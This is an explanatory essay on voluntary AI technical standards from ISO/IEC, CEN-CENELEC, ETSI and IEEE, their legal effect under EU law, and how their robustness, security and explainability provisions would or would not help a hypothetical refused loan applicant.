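# Technical standards for AI without legal force, and whether they can protect the people affected

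## What technical standards are and what it means that they have no legal force

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised standards body, that sets requirements, methods or guidance for a product, a service or an organisation. Standards fix the dimensions of paper and bank cards, and manufacturers use them to test household appliances. CEN-CENELEC, the two organisations that coordinate most European standardisation, have had a committee on the safety of toasters, coffee machines and heaters for fifty years. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory.

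Standards bodies have been working on technical standards for artificial intelligence since 2017. Much of this work covers six subjects: safety (whether a system can injure people), security (whether an attacker can corrupt it), robustness (whether it keeps working when its inputs change), explainability (whether a person can learn why it produced a result), transparency (what its makers disclose about it) and fairness (whether it treats groups of people differently without good reason).

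### The bodies that write AI standards

The main international committee is SC 42. It belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members represent countries. According to ISO, the committee was set up in 2017 and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Outside organisations such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) have liaison status, which lets them see documents and contribute to the work but not vote.

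Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body holds the secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts international standards from SC 42 and elsewhere and also develops its own. It writes new ones mainly where the international text does not fit EU law.

ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, is the third European body that EU law recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers with its own standards arm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a US government agency. It publishes voluntary frameworks after public consultation, and countries do not vote on them.

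### From proposal to published standard

Standards bodies follow different procedures, but *Standards at a glance*, a guide from Britain's AI Standards Hub, identifies six stages common to all of them. The first is a proposal, whose backers must show that the work is necessary, for example because the market needs it.

At ISO, experts then write a working draft and the committee comments on it. The next version goes to the national members, who collect comments at home and vote on that basis. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If it passes, the members have two months to vote yes or no on a final draft; otherwise it returns to the committee.

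The European process is similar. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes drafting by consensus, followed by a public enquiry in which anyone interested may comment. Depending on the votes and comments, CEN and CENELEC either publish the text or send it back for more work and a formal vote. National votes carry different weights in the formal vote, and Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* says that approval requires 71 per cent of the weighted votes.

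ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out that people who do not belong to their national standards body can still take part in the enquiry. They can comment, but only the national bodies can vote. Under CEN's guidance for those bodies, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each body is expected to seek out industry, public authorities and civil society in its own country and balance their opinions. A borrowers' association in Lisbon can therefore send in comments, but it influences the result through the Portuguese standards body.

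The last stages of developing a standard alone take most of a year. EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The formal vote closed in June, and the standard was published at the end of July.

Once a European standard is published, the standards body in every member country must give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The standard is reviewed within five years, according to *How are standards drafted*, a guide for small businesses from SBS. A national standard is not a national law, so a company in Austria or Spain remains as free as before to ignore it.

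### Requirements, guidance and information

Many of the documents this procedure produces contain no requirements. By convention, drafters write "shall" for a requirement, which a user has to meet before claiming conformity, and "should" for a recommendation, so an auditor cannot fail anyone against a document that contains only recommendations.

The type of document gives a first indication of how much it commits anyone to. CEN-CENELEC defines a technical report as a document containing informative material that is unsuitable for a standard or a technical specification. A technical specification may contain requirements, but it is provisional, and standards bodies tend to use it where the field is still developing. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a report now in preparation at JTC 21 as purely informative, with neither guidance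 nor requirements. However, a full international standard can also consist of guidance, as SC 42's document on AI risk management does.

Standards also differ in whether they cover a product or an organisation. An assessor can test an AI system against a product standard, for instance by measuring how often its output changes when the input changes slightly. Standards for organisations cover who is responsible for what, which records staff keep and how managers deal with complaints. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is of this type. So is EN 18286. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives its scope as the quality management system of organisations that provide AI. A firm can meet a standard for organisations and still sell a system that misjudges people, because the auditor has examined the firm's procedures and not the system's individual decisions.

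The official totals include all these types. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standardisation portal, Portail Qualité. An archived ISO page shows that SC 42 had published 6 and had 22 in development in December 2020. Adding the two committees' totals together would count some documents twice, since JTC 21 adopts some of SC 42's documents as its own.

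The table shows where the two committees stood on the six subjects in mid-2026. It draws on the Luxembourg data sheet and on ISO's published work programme, which lists the stage of each SC 42 project.

| Subject | Published by SC 42 or JTC 21 | Still in draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technical report on functional safety | Requirements for functional safety (TS 22440-1), at committee stage |
| Security | No dedicated document | European cybersecurity specifications (prEN 18282) |
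| Robustness | Overview, and a methodology using formal (mathematical) methods, for neural networks | Methodology using statistical methods |
| Explainability | Technical specification on objectives and approaches | No dedicated requirements document |
| Transparency | Taxonomy of the information to disclose | European standard on transparency (prEN 18229-2) |
| Fairness | Technical report on bias, and a technical specification on treating it | European requirements for managing bias (prEN 18283) |

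Security has the clearest published requirements, and they come from another body, ETSI, which issued a baseline set for AI models and systems in 2025. JTC 21's own draft went out to enquiry only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. For transparency, IEEE published a standard for autonomous systems in 2021, with levels that an assessor can test. The published texts on robustness and fairness offer methods. The bias specification "provides mitigation techniques", according to the scope reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. An engineer can learn from it how to reduce a disparity between groups, but not how small the disparity has to become. Neither committee had published safety or explainability requirements for the system itself.

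### One refused loan

Suppose Elena asks her bank for a 10,000-euro loan to replace her car. The bank scores applications with an AI system bought from a software company, and it turns her down because of her score. She works on short contracts and suspects that the system misread her income. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Elena is an affected person because the bank used the system to make a decision about her. She has no contract with the company that built it.

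Suppose also that a published standard describes how to test such systems on people with irregular incomes, and that the software company skipped the test. Elena cannot sue over that omission alone, because the standard is not a law and nobody promised her that they would follow it. She lacks a private right of action, which is an individual's right to sue over a breach of a rule without waiting for an authority to act. She may have other claims under statutes on discrimination, consumer credit or data protection, but she would have those even if the standard had never been written.

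### How a voluntary text gains legal effect

The most direct way to give a standard legal force is to pass a law that requires compliance with it by name. The standard is then as binding as the rest of that law, and whether Elena can enforce it depends on the remedies the legislature provided.

European product law usually takes a less direct route. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that supports an EU law. It then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority now has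 to disprove conformity. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that chooses another way to meet the law has to show that it is good enough.

This route gives Elena little she can use. The presumption benefits the provider and can make a complaint against a system harder to sustain. She cannot file a formal objection to the standard either. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that this procedure is open to the European Parliament and the member states. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but the ruling did not allow individuals to enforce those standards against a company.

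By October 2026, only one standard for AI had been cited in the Official Journal. This was EN 18286, whose citation the Commission announced on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one. (The briefing gives the second deadline as August 2025; a JTC 21 presentation to the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which fits better with a request renewed in mid-2025.) Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were missing. The rules for listed uses, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products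 from 2 August 2028. If Elena's bank refuses her today, the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to the system that scored her.

Where no suitable standard exists, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it issues itself and that carry the same presumption. In its brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) expects the Commission to use them more often. One reason is a lawsuit between the international standards organisations and the Commission, which has received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. The board worries that vague conditions for using common specifications could turn them from a fallback into a substitute for standardisation.

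A law can also give a standard or framework legal effect by naming it in a safe harbour, which protects organisations that follow it by giving them a legal defence or a presumption in their favour. Some US states have done this with NIST's risk framework.

A contract can make a standard binding. Elena's bank could require conformity with a standard as a condition of buying the scoring system, a public authority could put the same condition in a tender, and an insurer could put it in a policy. The supplier would then owe compliance to the buyer or the insurer under contract law. Elena is not a party to the contract, so she normally cannot claim anything under it.

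The remaining route is through the courts. In a negligence case, a judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what competent people in the trade considered reasonable at the time. This is the only route by which a voluntary standard can directly help an injured person. However, Elena would first need a claim that the law recognises, and many legal systems are reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss such as a refused loan. She would also need a copy of the standard and proof of what the software company did, which is mostly in the company's own files. Even then, departure from a standard is usually only one piece of evidence among others, and a company that complied can cite that as evidence of reasonable care.

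### The case against voluntary standards and the case for them

Critics start from the position of people like Elena, whom an AI system assesses. These people cannot insist that a company follow a standard, and in many cases they cannot find out whether it did. Companies supply much of the expertise that goes into a standard, and each company then decides whether to follow it. Critics conclude that protection depends on the goodwill of the organisations that the standard should restrain.

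The European Commission describes standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", but consensus among participants is less useful to people who are absent. In seminar slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described its right to give an opinion on drafts as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The ETUC has no practical way to influence votes, because it would have to persuade national bodies one by one and does not have 34 experts, one for each member. Some critics want to repair the system rather than replace it. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, asks for funding and easier access for weaker participants in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. It also insists that standards remain technical tools and stay out of workers' rights.

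Defenders reply that enforcement by the affected person is only one way to make a rule effective, and seldom the most important one. Few people have sued over a toaster standard, but toasters are generally safe because retailers will not stock an appliance that fails the tests. Similarly, a bank cannot examine the inner workings of a scoring model before buying it, so it asks for evidence that the model conforms to a standard. Insurers and supervisors also need a standard to judge against, and a provider that ignores it loses business without any court being involved. If this works, Elena benefits from the standard even though she has never heard of it. The European Commission makes a similar argument, expecting standards to build trust and so help the developers who adopt them compete.

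The toaster comparison is weaker than it looks. When an appliance catches fire, the buyer suffers and the retailer and insurer lose money, so all of them want it tested. The bank, not Elena, bought the scoring system, and wrongly refusing her costs the bank only the profit on one loan. It will probably never notice that loss, since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A buyer in this position has good reason to demand accuracy about the borrowers it accepts, but much less reason to demand fairness towards those it rejects. Market pressure protects Elena when someone with bargaining power shares her loss, or when a regulator makes them share it.

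The European record so far does not support defenders' further claim that standards adapt faster than law. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average, and its October 2026 proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation would cut that to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication, and the first harmonised standard under it took longer, counting from the request. International work is not obviously quicker. SC 42 published its basic vocabulary of AI in 2022, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed the amendment covering generative AI as a draft. NIST was faster, adding a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, eighteen months after its framework appeared, but it does not need the agreement of dozens of national bodies.

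Reaching consensus seems to take most of the time, but consensus is also the main reason to trust the result. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package for AI. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The law firm CMS reports that supporters see a fair balance between urgency and transparency, while some of the drafters expect serious harm to standardisation. Outsiders can still comment during the enquiry, but when a draft skips the formal vote, national bodies lose the chance to vote down a text that ignored those comments.

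### Four questions for each case

Neither position can be settled in general, because standards differ so much in content and in the legal effect they have acquired. Asking the same four questions on Elena's behalf in each case makes the cases comparable.

1. What does the document demand? A requirement with a threshold, the number or level that separates passing a test from failing it, constrains a provider far more than a list of techniques does.
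2. Who may read it? Standards bodies sell many of their texts, whereas NIST gives its framework away. The Commission's October proposal would provide free access to standards developed under EU law, but Parliament and Council have yet to adopt it.
3. What follows if an organisation ignores it? The answer may be a fine, a lost contract or certificate, a weaker defence in court, or nothing.
4. What can the affected person do? Elena might be able to obtain an explanation, complain to an authority that has the power to act, have the decision reviewed or claim compensation. A penalty that the bank pays to the state may deter the next mistake, but it does not get her the loan.

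## Robustness and security standards and the thresholds they leave open

A robust AI system keeps giving correct output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. If an applicant's payslip is slightly blurred, or she rounds her rent to the nearest fifty euros, a robust scoring system reaches the same decision. A secure AI system resists deliberate attack. An attacker may insert false records into the system's training data (data poisoning) or craft an input that causes a mistake. Robustness and security overlap because a crafted input is also a changed input.

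Standards bodies have published more on robustness and security than on most other subjects in AI. Their documents describe in detail how to test a system but mostly leave the organisation to decide what counts as passing.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

SC 42 deals with the robustness of neural networks, models built from many simple connected calculating units, in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The series opens with an overview, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021) that defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No real system could meet that definition literally, but the overview also describes a more practical procedure. The organisation states its robustness goals, chooses metrics, writes a test protocol, runs the tests, and decides from the results whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the organisation returns to an earlier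 step, where it may plan new tests but may also modify the metrics.

The overview sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data and compare it with a threshold. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. ISO/IEC cautions that none measures robustness as a whole, and calls the evaluation "case-specific" because organisations need different goals.

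### Stating and proving a robustness property

Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full international standard, covers formal methods. The user builds a mathematical model of everything the system can do and writes the requirement as a mathematical statement. A tool such as a solver then checks the statement against the model and returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

One such requirement is stability, meaning that the output stays the same while the input varies within set limits. Part 2 recommends a stability criterion for any decision that a neural network makes. The user has to specify at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. ISO/IEC gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car. The property could be that the network still labels it a car at every rotation of up to 5 degrees.

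In symbols, let x be the input, D(x) the decision, and ε (epsilon) the most that any single input value may change. The decision is stable at x if

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Suppose the system that scored Elena uses only three inputs: her monthly income and monthly debt repayments, both in thousands of euros, and her years in her current job. It is a linear classifier, so it multiplies the inputs by fixed weights (2, −1 and 0.5), adds the results and approves anyone who scores above a cut-off. Elena scored 0.7 below the cut-off, a distance called her margin. How large could the errors in her data be without changing the refusal?

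In the worst case, every input is wrong by the full ε to her disadvantage. Correcting her income would then raise her score by 2ε, correcting her repayments by ε and correcting her time in the job by 0.5ε. The total is 3.5ε, the largest increase possible within the limit. The refusal therefore stands as long as 3.5ε is at most 0.7, which means ε is at most 0.2.

The system passes if the software company sets ε at 0.1, because the score can then move by at most 0.35, but the same model fails for the same applicant at 0.3, where the score can move by up to 1.05. The counterexample is a version of Elena with 300 euros more income, 300 euros less in repayments and about sixteen more weeks in her job, whom the system would have approved. If the company measured time in the job in months instead of years and adjusted the weight to match, the limit on ε would rise from 0.2 to about 0.23, although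 the system would make exactly the same decisions.

A proof of this kind covers one application, and ISO/IEC describes such guarantees as local to the sample tested. For an applicant with a margin of only 0.1, the decision would already be unstable at ε = 0.03. The company could not promise stability for all possible applicants, because someone can always fall just short of the cut-off. It could report the share of applicants whose decisions are stable, but then it would need a second threshold for how large that share has to be.

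A system can also be stable without being correct. One that refused everybody would be perfectly stable at any ε. If the system read Elena's income as 400 euros too low, the correct figure would have added 0.8 to her score and got her the loan. The system would still have passed a test at ε = 0.1, because that test covers only smaller errors.

A line of arithmetic is enough to determine whether a linear classifier is robust. Neural networks are harder to check because the effect of one input depends on the others, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly.

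### Testing by sampling

Part 3 adds statistical methods, which involve testing many inputs and counting the failures. It is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a text dated December 2025, and the vote had closed by June 2026, according to the ISO/IEC status page.

Sampling can cover far more varied conditions than a proof can, but it may miss the cases that matter. Suppose an engineer tests Elena's example at ε = 0.3 by drawing the three changes at random, with every value in the range equally likely. About 3.3 per cent of the draws reverse the refusal. The system passes if the company tolerates a 5 per cent failure rate, but not if it tolerates only 1 per cent. It fails the formal test at the same ε because that test allows no counterexamples.

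Another method in the draft compares performance under expected and unexpected conditions. Suppose the scoring system judges 92 per cent of applicants with regular incomes correctly and 85 per cent of those with irregular incomes. The drop is 7 percentage points, so the system counts as robust if the threshold is 10 points but not if it is 5.

For both methods, the draft gives no figure for the threshold and requires the organisation to set one before the assessment. The organisation must take account of the task, the use and existing good practice, and justify its choice in the documentation. A system "shall be considered robust" if the result is below the threshold, so a company's claim of conformity on this basis means that its system did better than a number the company chose.

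The organisation also has some discretion over when to set the threshold. It should normally do so when it first plans the system, but ISO/IEC lets it wait until design and development and then set the threshold "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is sensible because developers often cannot know what is achievable until they have built something. But a developer who has already seen the baseline can also choose a threshold that the system is sure to meet.

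The organisation also defines the domain, the range of inputs it intends the system to handle. ISO/IEC gives the example of speech recognition designed for the German spoken in Germany. Austrian German is outside that domain, and testing the system on it can inform users without implying that the system was built for Austrians. The software company could likewise define its domain as applicants with permanent contracts, which would exclude Elena, who works on short contracts. The draft requires the company to document whether it is testing inside or outside the domain, but does not require it to test both.

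The monitoring provisions would help her more. Once a system is in operation, the organisation has to regularly collect data representative of its actual use and test it against the same thresholds. A bank with many applicants on short contracts would then show up as a mismatch with the domain. How often the organisation has to collect and test this data depends on its own risk assessment.

A European standard could narrow these choices. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the ten areas for which the Commission requested harmonised standards, but work on a robustness standard has barely begun. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, shows an earlier plan to cover accuracy and robustness in one part of a larger standard. That part now covers transparency, and a separate DIN entry gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a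 new project on robustness alone.

### The ETSI baseline for security

Organisations already have a published European security standard with requirements for AI, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI (2025) first issued the principles as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard that December. One definition in the standard still refers to "the voluntary Code".

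The 13 principles contain 72 provisions. Of these, 49 are requirements and 23 are only recommendations.

| Phase | Requirements | Recommendations | Example of a requirement | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 | 8 | Assess security risks before deciding to create the system | Build in the means for human oversight |
| Development | 22 | 9 | Test every system before releasing it | Use independent security testers |
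| Deployment | 4 | 1 | Tell users about limitations and possible failures | Support users and affected entities after an incident |
| Maintenance | 3 | 5 | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| End of life | 2 | 0 | Delete data securely when retiring a system | None |

The requirements mostly concern activities an auditor can check, such as training staff, keeping an inventory and testing models. The closest to a performance requirement is that systems must be able to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It does not specify how strong an attack or how unusual an input, so testing is compulsory but has no pass mark. The organisation running the system must apply controls to the risks it has identified, but it may weigh their cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". For Elena's bank, that means the bank's tolerance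 for its own losses.

The ETSI standard relies more on recommendations once a system is released. It requires a bank to log what its scoring system does, but only recommends analysing those logs for signs of poisoned data or gradual changes in behaviour. If an attack distorted the scores of people on short contracts, the bank's logs could contain the evidence, but the standard would not require anyone to look for it.

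The document hardly covers Elena. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system, which here means the bank's loan officers. ETSI defines a separate group, "affected entities", as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. This may be a drafting slip, but the literal wording excludes an applicant whom the system has just refused. Even if the definition included Elena, she would benefit only from the recommendation to support affected entities during and after a security incident. The organisation should agree the process for this support in its contracts with end-users, and Elena has no such contract.

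She can at least read the standard, because ETSI publishes it for free. She can also expect any company that follows it to publish a policy on how outsiders may report security weaknesses, since that is one of its 49 requirements. Such a policy is useful to a security researcher, but much less useful to someone who wants a decision reviewed.

The ETSI standard has no special status under EU law. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Its practical force comes mainly from contracts. An organisation that follows it must carry out due diligence on outside suppliers and should make sure they follow it too, which gives a bank, for example, a reason to write the standard into its purchase terms. Otherwise, it matters mainly as evidence in court, such as in a product liability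 claim.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft

In October 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a full international standard that consists of guidance on AI security. It comes from SC 27, the information security committee, and its stated aim is to provide information to organisations that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a specialist reference site, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a system's input. It has about a page on each threat, explaining what it is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and limit it. The commentary notes that the standard covers threats that concern the owner of an AI system and leaves out those that concern users or third parties.

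The European draft, prEN 18282, is more ambitious. JTC 21 wrote it to support the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, and CEN-CENELEC opened it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. The version reproduced by iTeh Standards covers data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself), crafted inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these. Separate clauses cover testing and documentation. The annex on AI-specific assets is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements, but the annex of recommended organisational controls is only informative.

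According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. If those criteria are precise, the draft could limit a provider's discretion more than EN 304 223 does. According to its introduction, however, the draft aims at an "appropriate" level of security for the system's purpose and context. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid because defences change quickly, but it means the provider makes the first judgement about what is attainable.

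The German enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, and a copy of the draft cost at least 149.80 euros, according to DIN (2026). iTeh Standards lists January 2027 as the planned publication date. If the draft skips the formal vote under the exceptional procedure for AI standards, CEN-CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. An organisation that objected to vague acceptance criteria could then see the text published unchanged and cited in the Official Journal.

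### What a passed test predicts

A test helps people like Elena only if systems that pass it fail less often in real use. The standards bodies claim little on this point. In its overview, ISO/IEC accepts that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance, and that mathematical validation usually needs approximations. ETSI warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied its controls.

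How well a test predicts a system's performance depends heavily on whether the test data resemble the people the system will later judge. The scoring system judges 92 per cent of applicants with regular incomes correctly, and 85 per cent of those with irregular ones. If one in ten people in the test data has an irregular income, its overall accuracy is 91.3 per cent. At a bank where half the applicants have irregular incomes, its accuracy is only 88.5 per cent. ISO/IEC makes the same point with a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women, whose performance can change when 80 per cent of the speakers are men.

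Better evidence would come from following systems after release and comparing failures among those that passed with failures among those that did not. The draft of Part 3 offers no such evidence, and the research it cites consists of papers on methods. EN 304 223 gives no failure rates either. Open thresholds also make such a study harder. One company may have passed its system at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.3, so a researcher who counted both as "passed" would be mixing two different tests. The monitoring that Part 3 requires could supply the missing data, because companies would apply the same thresholds before and after release, but the draft does not require them to publish the results.

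This weakens the comparison with household appliances. A retailer that asks for a tested toaster knows roughly what the test involved, but a bank that asks only for a "robustness-tested" scoring system has to find out which changes the supplier tried and how many failures it accepted.

### Should thresholds depend on the use?

Standards writers have a good reason for leaving the numbers open. A 5-degree rotation is a reasonable test for photographs of cars but does not apply to a loan application. An error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could be intolerable in a medical device. Any single value of ε for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others, and a number fixed in 2026 might soon be out of date. JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, also leaves acceptable levels open.

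The argument justifies different thresholds for different uses, but not letting two companies that score the same kind of loan each choose their own. For consumer credit, a standard or a supervisor could require, for example, that an error of 200 euros in recorded income must not reverse more than a stated share of decisions. This minimum would need occasional revision, and some companies would do no more than meet it. Even so, it would protect Elena better than a threshold that a company can set after seeing its own results.

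The organisations that build and run the systems currently choose the thresholds. Under the draft of Part 3, the organisation that assesses the network sets the threshold and justifies it. Under EN 304 223, the organisation that runs the system decides how much risk to accept. The overview mentions that "relevant stakeholders" may approve the decision criteria, but as a technical report it cannot require anyone to ask them. A stricter threshold may mean more data, more testing or a delayed release for the organisations, while an unstable refusal does them little harm.

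It is also hard for an applicant to find out which threshold the organisation chose. The draft of Part 3 requires the organisation to record the threshold and the reasons for it, but not to publish them. ETSI requires companies to tell end-users about limitations and possible failures, but only recommends that developers share their test findings with the organisation that runs the system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will oblige providers to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested a system against, but in instructions for use that go to the bank rather than the applicant.

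Elena would not find the figure by buying the standards either. A 23-page copy of Part 2 costs 193 US dollars from one reseller, and the draft of Part 3 costs 67 Swiss francs from ISO. Both would explain how a company can choose a threshold, but the threshold that applied to her is in the software company's files. If she knew that the company had tested only for errors of up to 100 euros, she could point out that the test did not cover a 400-euro mistake in her income. She can ask the bank for the number, but neither the draft of Part 3 nor EN 304 223 obliges the bank to disclose it.

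## Explainability standards and the legal right to an explanation

Unlike the standards on robustness and security, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, obliges the bank to explain to Elena, if she asks, why its automated system refused her. If the bank does not explain, she can go to an authority or a court. Standards bodies have also written documents on explainability, so we can directly compare a voluntary text with an enforceable right.

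### What the standards cover

SC 42 published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. Most of it is a catalogue of methods. ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as the property of a system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. The audience matters because people use explanations for different purposes. A developer repairing a system needs to know about its inner workings. A loan applicant, one of ISO/IEC's examples, gets more from an explanation that focuses on what she can understand and change.

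An explanation can be global, describing how a model generally reaches its results, or local, describing a single decision. Elena needs a local one. ISO/IEC also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what influenced a decision, from a justification, which identifies grounds that would have been enough for it, whether or not the system used them. The system might mark Elena down mainly for her short time in her job, while the bank tells her that her income was too low. If low income alone would have justified a refusal, the bank has given her a justification, which ISO/IEC counts as an explanation.

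ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for end users can put comprehension before "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". This is reasonable because a complete account of a neural network would be useless to an applicant, but it leaves the bank free to pick the reason that is easiest to defend.

BSI, the British standards body, promotes the specification as "ensuring decisions can be clearly and meaningfully explained to those impacted". This overstates what the document does. It describes methods and gives guidance on when they apply. It has a short clause on the people a system affects, but an organisation can follow the guidance without ever writing to any of them.

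ISO/IEC 12792 is a transparency taxonomy, an ordered list of what an organisation can disclose about the context of an AI system, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) adopts it unchanged as a European standard. The entries include unsuitable uses, known limitations and biases in the data. They describe the system and not its individual decisions, so a bank could complete the whole list without mentioning Elena's application. The bank does not have to complete the list, because an organisation may weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and "define the appropriate level of transparency" for its own use. Reading both documents costs 385 Swiss francs, 204 for the specification and 181 for the taxonomy.

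IEEE 7001-2021, the standard with testable levels, is free to read. It grades the transparency of an autonomous system, whether a robot or software, from level 0 (none) to level 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and experts in legal disputes. Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues (2021), who worked on the draft, describe the scheme in *IEEE P7001*. On the users' scale, a user can ask the system why it has just done something at level 3, and what it would do in another situation at level 4.

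A loan applicant such as Elena would benefit from both functions. However, the standard does not decide which level a particular system has to reach. The bank's loan officer operates the scoring system, so Elena would more naturally count as a member of the public than as a user. A supplier could therefore reach level 4 for users while she still had nobody to ask.

The European draft series prEN 18229 is meant to support the AI Act, and its numbering changed during 2026. In February, ETUC described Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. Part 1 went to DIN and the other national standards bodies for public enquiry on 28 May, and DIN held the German enquiry on Part 3 until 7 October. The stage of Part 2 is less clear because Portail Qualité's July list shows it only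 as under development.

According to StandICT.eu's listing, Part 2 will contain requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. As with robustness, the bank would receive the information but would not have to pass it on to Elena. The draft on logging also leaves out the applicant. It defines traceability, for the purposes of the AI Act, as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct how a system was working. Yet the bank may need the same logs to explain an old decision to her.

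### Two explanations of one refusal

The three-factor scoring model from the robustness example shows how much depends on the method of explanation. Suppose the system recorded a monthly income of 1,600 euros for Elena, monthly debt repayments of 400 euros and one year in her current job. With amounts in thousands of euros, her score is

2 × 1.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.3.

The cut-off is 4, so she is 0.7 short.

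The bank could explain this using the weight of each factor. Listing the terms of the sum would mislead Elena, because income contributes 3.2 points and would look like her greatest strength. The bank therefore has to compare her with another person. For each factor, it subtracts that person's value from Elena's and multiplies the difference by the weight. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, is equivalent to this calculation with the average of a reference group as the comparison, provided the model is linear and SHAP treats its factors as independent.

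The table compares her with the average approved applicant, who scores 5, and with an applicant right at the cut-off.

| Factor | Elena's record | Average approved applicant | Effect on her score | Applicant at the cut-off | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,600 | €2,000 | −0.8 | €1,900 | −0.6 |
| Monthly repayments | €400 | €500 | +0.1 | €300 | −0.1 |
| Time in job | 1 year | 3 years | −1.0 | 1 year | 0 |
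| Total | | | −1.7 | | −0.7 |

In the first comparison, Elena's short time in her job is the main reason for the refusal. In the second, the main reason is her income, and her time in the job has no effect. Both calculations are correct, and the bank chooses which one to send her.

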